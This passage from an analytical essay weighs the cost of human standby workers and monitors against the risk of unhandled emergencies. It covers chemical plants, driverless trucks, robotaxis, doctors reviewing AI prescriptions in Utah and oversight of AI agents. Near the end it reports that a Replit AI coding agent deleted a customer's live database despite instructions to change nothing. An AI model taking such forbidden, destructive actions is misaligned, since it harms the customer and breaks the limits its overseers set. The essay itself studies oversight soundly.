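A common convention for a record with no events is to count half an event. That gives 0.5 unhandled emergencies in 200,000 hours, or 2.5 per million hours, which matches the estimate from a gamma prior with a = 0.5 and b close to zero. The 95% upper bound, from the rule of three, is 15 per million hours. The value of each post is the rate × 0.75 × $15 million.

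| | Unhandled emergencies per million hours | Value of the post per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 2.5 | $28 |
| Break-even rate | 6.2 | $70 |
| 95% upper bound | 15 | $169 |

The break-even rate is one unhandled emergency per 161,000 hours. The ten plants' 200,000 hours without one are too few to show whether the true rate is higher or lower, because plants running at exactly the break-even rate would have a 29% chance of the same record. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take 482,000 hours without an unhandled emergency, which the ten plants would need another 3.2 years to reach.

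These figures apply only if the company would know that a worker had rescued a plant. If it knows only that no accident happened, the ceiling is four times as high, at 60 per million hours, and the post could be worth up to $675 an hour. Recording every rescue is therefore an easy way to narrow the range.

Workers also make mistakes. If they shut down a plant unnecessarily once every 50,000 hours and each shutdown costs $200,000, their mistakes cost an average of $4 an hour, and the central value falls from $28 to $24. The rest of the example leaves out this cost to keep the arithmetic simple.

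### One worker for ten plants

The company could instead put one worker in a central control room, at a cost of $7 an hour per plant. If the rescue probability fell to 60% because the worker was farther away, the worker would prevent $225 of expected loss an hour across the ten plants at the central rate, about three times the cost of the post. The post would pay for itself if the worker succeeded 19% of the time.

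Ten on-site workers would cost $630 an hour more than the control-room worker. They would prevent another $56 of loss at the central rate and another $338 at the upper bound, so the control-room worker is the better choice at either rate, and the company doesn't need a more precise estimate of the rate to decide.

Suppose instead that half of each plant's emergencies come from events that hit all ten plants at once, and the control-room worker can help only one plant in time. The average rescue probability then falls to 33%. The control-room worker is still worth keeping, because the post prevents $124 of loss an hour at the central rate. But at the upper bound, ten on-site workers would now prevent $945 more loss an hour than the control-room worker, which is enough to justify their extra cost of $630 an hour.

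The clean record is also weaker evidence about shared failures, such as a bad software update that hits all ten plants. The plants ran side by side, so the record covers only 20,000 hours in which a shared failure could have happened. By the rule of three, shared failures could still happen as often as once every nine months. Each extra control-room worker would save another 0.6 plants per shared failure on average, so the post would pay for itself if these failures came at least once every 15 years. The company can't rule that out after 2.3 years. It may find better evidence about some causes elsewhere, such as the electricity grid's record of power cuts.

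### Buying equipment instead

Now suppose the company can install a shutdown system with its own sensors at each plant. Each system costs $10 an hour and stops half of the unhandled emergencies. The table gives the total hourly cost for all ten plants, including both spending and expected losses.

| Arrangement | Central rate, separate emergencies | Central rate, half shared | Upper bound, separate emergencies | Upper bound, half shared |
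|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on standby | $375 | $375 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| Ten on-site workers | $794 | $794 | $1,263 | $1,263 |
| One control-room worker | $220 | $321 | $970 | $1,578 |
| Shutdown systems only | $288 | $288 | $1,225 | $1,225 |
| Shutdown systems and one control-room worker | $245 | $290 | $620 | $890 |

Combining the shutdown systems with one control-room worker is the cheapest option at the upper bound. At the central rate, it costs at most $25 an hour more than the cheapest option, so it is a good choice for a company that doesn't know which column applies to it. Ten on-site workers are never the cheapest option.

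On-site workers prevent 75% of the losses. The combination would pass the equivalence test if the emergencies are separate, because it prevents 80%, but it would fail if half of them are shared, because it then prevents only 68%. A regulator should therefore ask mainly about shared failures.

The 80% also assumes that the worker does as well in the emergencies the shutdown systems miss as in other emergencies. And if all ten shutdown systems run the same faulty software, they could fail together.

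### Deciding before the record is long enough

An on-site post costs $70 an hour and prevents an expected $28 of loss an hour. A company might reasonably pay the extra $42 as insurance if a $15 million loss would bankrupt it. A regulator might require the post because the plant's neighbours would bear much of the harm and have no say in the staffing.

Always planning for the upper bound is a poor way to be cautious, though, because the company would spend the most where it had the least information, even on operations that were probably safe. A new operation with only 20,000 clean hours has an upper bound of 150 per million, which would justify spending nearly $1,700 an hour on each post.

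Keeping a post a little longer can also be worthwhile because rebuilding a disbanded team is slow and expensive. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate at one plant is 1 per million hours and a 10% chance that it is 16 per million, so the average is still 2.5 per million. If the rate turns out to be 16 per million, the post is worth $180 an hour, and the company will want it back if it has cut it. Hiring and training new workers would take two years and cost $1 million.

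Disbanding the team now therefore risks losing $110 an hour for two years plus the $1 million, about $2.9 million in total. A 10% chance of that loss has an expected cost of about $293,000. Keeping the team costs $42 an hour more than it is expected to save, which adds up to $293,000 in about nine and a half months. The company should wait if it can find out the true rate within that time, and otherwise disband the team now.

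Watching the plant won't give an answer that quickly, because even at the higher rate, it has an 87% chance of another year without an unhandled emergency. The company has to use the time for tests, such as replaying hundreds of past faults in a simulator without the worker's help. If it plans no tests, the possibility of learning more is no reason to keep the post.

There is more reason to wait before removing standby workers when the removal is hard to reverse. US regulators have allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years, as Funk (2026) reports in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. If these vehicles began to fail in ways that a safety driver could correct, Zoox would have to rebuild them or take them off the road, because a driver would have no wheel to steer with. The cap on deployment limits how many vehicles would be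 affected.

### The case against keeping too many

At the central rate, an on-site worker makes one rescue every 533,000 hours, so the company would pay about $37 million in staffing to prevent one $15 million loss. A control-room worker costs about $4.7 million per rescue if emergencies are separate, and the shutdown systems cost $8 million per emergency stopped.

The ten on-site posts together cost $6.1 million a year, which could pay for better safeguards. This is the strongest argument against overstaffing, but it holds only if the company buys those safeguards, because cutting the posts and keeping all the savings would make its plants more dangerous.

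Extra people can also make an operation less safe. They may be in danger themselves, like a ship's crew. They may also give designers a reason to leave out other protection, as when Uber relied on its test driver and turned off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Spreading the work among too many people leaves each of them with less practice. At the central rate, an on-site post would face an unhandled emergency about once every 46 years, compared with more than once every five years for the control-room post.

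A staffing rule can keep a safer system out of use. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs at least as much to staff as an ordinary taxi, so requiring one permanently would remove most of the reason to run robotaxis. If the cars crash less often than human drivers even without a safety driver, as Waymo's record suggests, people would be hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided. This is a good reason to let the requirement expire once the evidence shows that the cars are safer, but companies should still have to collect that evidence.

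### Aurora puts an observer back

Aurora started commercial driverless trucking in Texas in spring 2025 and put an observer in the driver's seat less than three weeks later, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Aurora's chief executive explains in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the truckmaker PACCAR asked for this because its trucks contained some prototype parts. The observer had already been riding in the back on some trips.

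It isn't clear what the observer could do in an emergency. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle", while Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. An observer who isn't allowed to touch the controls has a rescue probability close to zero in a driving emergency, though they could still report problems or help after a breakdown. A company has to decide what the observer is allowed to do before it can value the post.

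Urmson was confident that the truck didn't need an observer, citing 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. The tests may be good evidence, depending on what they covered, but the miles are almost no evidence. Even if there were no crashes in those miles, the rule of three would only put the crash rate below one per 2,000 miles. PACCAR's request was reasonable because no road record could yet show that the prototype parts were safe, and moving an observer who was often on board anyway was a small change.

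By June 2026 Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles autonomously, according to Paxton (2026), *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. If none of those miles had included a serious crash, the upper bound on the serious crash rate would be about 7 per million miles. That is still at least 30 times the human benchmarks that Waymo uses for city driving, although motorway trucking needs its own benchmark. In July, Aurora began introducing trucks from a different manufacturer, International (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). PACCAR's prototype parts are no reason to put an observer in those trucks, but new hardware brings its own uncertainties.

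Another truck developer, Kodiak, plans to remove its observers between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026. It says its trucks are completing the route without the observer taking control (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026)). A hundred such runs would show only that observers take over on fewer than about 3% of trips. Kodiak also says its safety case, the structured argument that the truck is safe enough, is 93% complete (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026)). That figure measures how much of the work on the safety case is done, and the remaining 7% could include the emergencies in which an observer matters most.

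### Robotaxis without safety monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin with a safety monitor in the front of every car. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that the company began offering rides without a monitor in "a few" vehicles in January 2026. Tesla's head of AI said the company would mix these cars into the monitored fleet and increase their share over time, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

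At first, some of the monitors only moved to another car. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) describes a passenger's video of staff following a robotaxi in a separate vehicle. Someone in a following car can help after a crash but probably can't stop the robotaxi from hitting a pedestrian. The switch therefore made a rescue less likely without saving the monitors' wages. It could still make sense as a short test of how the car drives with no monitor inside.

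By August the monitors appeared to be gone. Volunteers had logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. If those rides were a random sample, at most about 2% of Tesla's rides still had a monitor. But 170 rides are far too few to show that the cars are safe. A passenger had recently filmed one car driving through a line of plastic bollards. A monitor might have braked in time, but one video isn't enough to tell how often a monitor would help.

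Mixing monitored and unmonitored cars is a good way to withdraw staff if the company uses it as an experiment. The company would have to choose at random each morning which cars carry a monitor, send both groups to the same streets, and publish each group's crashes. Detecting a doubling of the crash rate would take about 69 crashes across the two groups. The company could reach that number by counting minor crashes, though these would be weaker evidence about deaths.

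The robotaxi developer Nuro removed its safety drivers in smaller steps. It began testing Lucid cars with a driver in December 2025, then used simulation and a closed course before testing without one on public roads, according to Faisal (2026), *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*. The driverless road tests began in November 2026. Employees will ride first, and the public in early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026). This order protects paying passengers from the earliest faults, but pedestrians and other drivers are exposed to them from the first day of driverless road tests.

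### Doctors who check an AI's prescriptions

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams. Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. In the first stage, of 100 patients, two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the second stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, doctors review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

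The pilot can move to the next stage only if the AI's prescriptions match the doctors' judgment 95% of the time, there are no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. Utah's other pilots let AI renew existing prescriptions. In one of these, run by Legion, doctors check the first 250 requests beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, and the AI must agree with them over 98% of the time in the first group and over 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

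The rule of three shows what these numbers of patients could establish if doctors found no harmful prescription at all.

| Cases without a harmful prescription | 95% upper bound on the harmful share | Chance of a clean record if 1 in 200 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 1% |

A hundred patients are enough to catch an AI that often chooses the wrong cream, but not one that seriously harms one patient in 200. The number of cases needed depends on how much damage a harmful prescription does. Suppose a doctor's check costs $6 and stops every harmful prescription, each of which would do $1,000 of damage. The check pays for itself if more than 0.6% of prescriptions are harmful, so 500 cases without a harmful prescription would be just enough to justify dropping it. If the damage were $100,000, the company would need about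 50,000 such cases. Acne creams are a sensible place to start, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne, but its thresholds shouldn't be used for riskier medicines.

The first stage is much more informative than most records of standby workers because the AI commits to a prescription before a doctor sees it, so the company can see what would have happened without the doctor. The adverse-event count is less useful at this stage because doctors approve every prescription and might be the reason the count is low.

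Agreement is also a rough measure of safety. If doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and a disagreement about a dangerous allergy matters far more than one about the strength of a cream. The company should grade each disagreement by the harm the prescription would have caused. Doctronic, which runs another renewal pilot, does something like this. It rated the disagreements reported in its early months as minor-to-moderate risk at most, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

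Random sampling in the last stage is meant to detect a rise in the error rate, since a doctor who reviews 10% of prescriptions will miss most individual errors. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. If 5% are wrong, that chance falls below 1%. Small samples can therefore detect a large rise in the error rate, but not a slight one.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous" (Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026)). They do, but continuous review is worth paying for only while it catches enough harm. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) makes a more serious criticism, that companies set their own benchmarks and deploy first while promising to study performance later. Utah must approve each step of the acne pilot, however, and the contract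 forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes (Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)). Liability gives the company a reason to keep checking after the rules stop requiring it, though only for harm that patients can trace to the AI.

Staged plans don't always advance on schedule. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors had agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, or 97% after a second doctor reviewed the disputed ones. Either figure would fall short of the 98% that Legion needs. A company planning a staged withdrawal should budget for the possibility that it will have to keep the doctors.

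### AI agents in software and offices

Companies also give software and office work to AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. The formula applies here too. If an on-call engineer costs $70 an hour, a serious failure costs $2 million, and the engineer prevents half of these failures, then staffing the post around the clock breaks even when a serious failure would otherwise happen once every 14,000 hours, or about every 20 months.

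Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but reversed the decision in August 2025 after accepting that it still needed them. Customers call a bank all day, so a shortage of staff shows up within weeks. A company that wrongly cut its standby workers might not find out for years, because emergencies are rare.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software installation sent a large number of unintended orders to the stock market. The system was ordinary automation rather than AI, but the case shows how fast software can do damage. US regulators found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the servers where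 it was working. The firm had people available but lacked a clear alarm and a rehearsed way to stop trading. Because it was losing roughly $10 million a minute, an automatic limit on losses would have helped more than another engineer.

Limits and backups can also make other failures much less harmful. In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The customer recovered the data by restoring an earlier version, and Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. An agent without access to live data can't delete it, which leaves less for a standby worker to prevent.

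For most AI agents, the inputs to the formula are missing:

- how often agents fail in ways that other software wouldn't catch
- how many hours or tasks they have completed, which is needed to turn failures into a rate
- what would have happened each time a person stepped in
- how often on-call staff succeed in surprise drills
- how large the worst losses could be, including losses to customers and outsiders
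- how many agents depend on the same model, password or cloud service.

Agents' dependence on a shared model is easy to underestimate. A thousand agents can complete 200,000 hours of work in just over eight days, but if they all use the same model, that record covers only 200 hours of exposure to a fault in it. A faulty update could affect all of them at once. Developers also replace models often, so the record soon goes out of date.

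A company can collect most of these inputs itself. It can log every action that a person blocks, have reviewers judge what the action would have done, and stage failures on a copy of its systems. Until then, it can calculate the break-even failure rate and ask its engineers whether failures that frequent would surprise them. If not, it should keep the standby post.

### When to restore a post or remove one

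Before removing a standby post, the company should decide what conditions would lead it to restore the post. After an accident, managers who cut the post may be tempted to call the accident a freak event, while workers who opposed the cut may treat it as proof that the cut was a mistake.

Suppose the chemical company removes its on-site workers after 200,000 clean hours and puts nothing in their place. After each unhandled emergency, it can update the central estimate by adding 0.5 to the number of such emergencies and dividing by the total hours. The estimate rises above the break-even rate if one emergency happens before the total reaches 241,000 hours, or two before 402,000. The ten plants would reach 241,000 hours less than six months after removing the workers, so a single emergency in that time would be enough reason to bring them back.

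Other changes should trigger a review before anyone is hurt:

- a major change to the software or equipment, like the prototype parts in Aurora's trucks
- a fault that affects several machines at once, or requests for help that wait longer than an emergency would allow
- a safeguard that fails a test, or drill results well below the figure used in the decision
- a rise in the possible loss. At the central rate, an on-site post pays for itself once an unhandled emergency costs more than $37 million.

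Someone can return temporarily while the company investigates, and restoring the post at one plant or in a few cars may be enough.

A standby post can be cut when the upper bound on its value falls below its cost, which takes 482,000 clean hours in the example. It can be cut sooner if replays show that the automation handles nearly all the serious faults, or if a cheaper safeguard does as well in the same tests. To pass an equivalence test, the safeguard must prevent at least as much loss as the post does, including in shared failures.

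The company also needs a way to bring trained people back quickly. If it decides to restore the posts and rebuilding the team takes two years, the ten plants will run for a combined 175,000 hours in the meantime. At the upper-bound rate, they would have two or three more unhandled emergencies in that time. If the company kept a few former operators in other jobs, drilled them regularly and kept the manual controls working, it could fill the posts within weeks.
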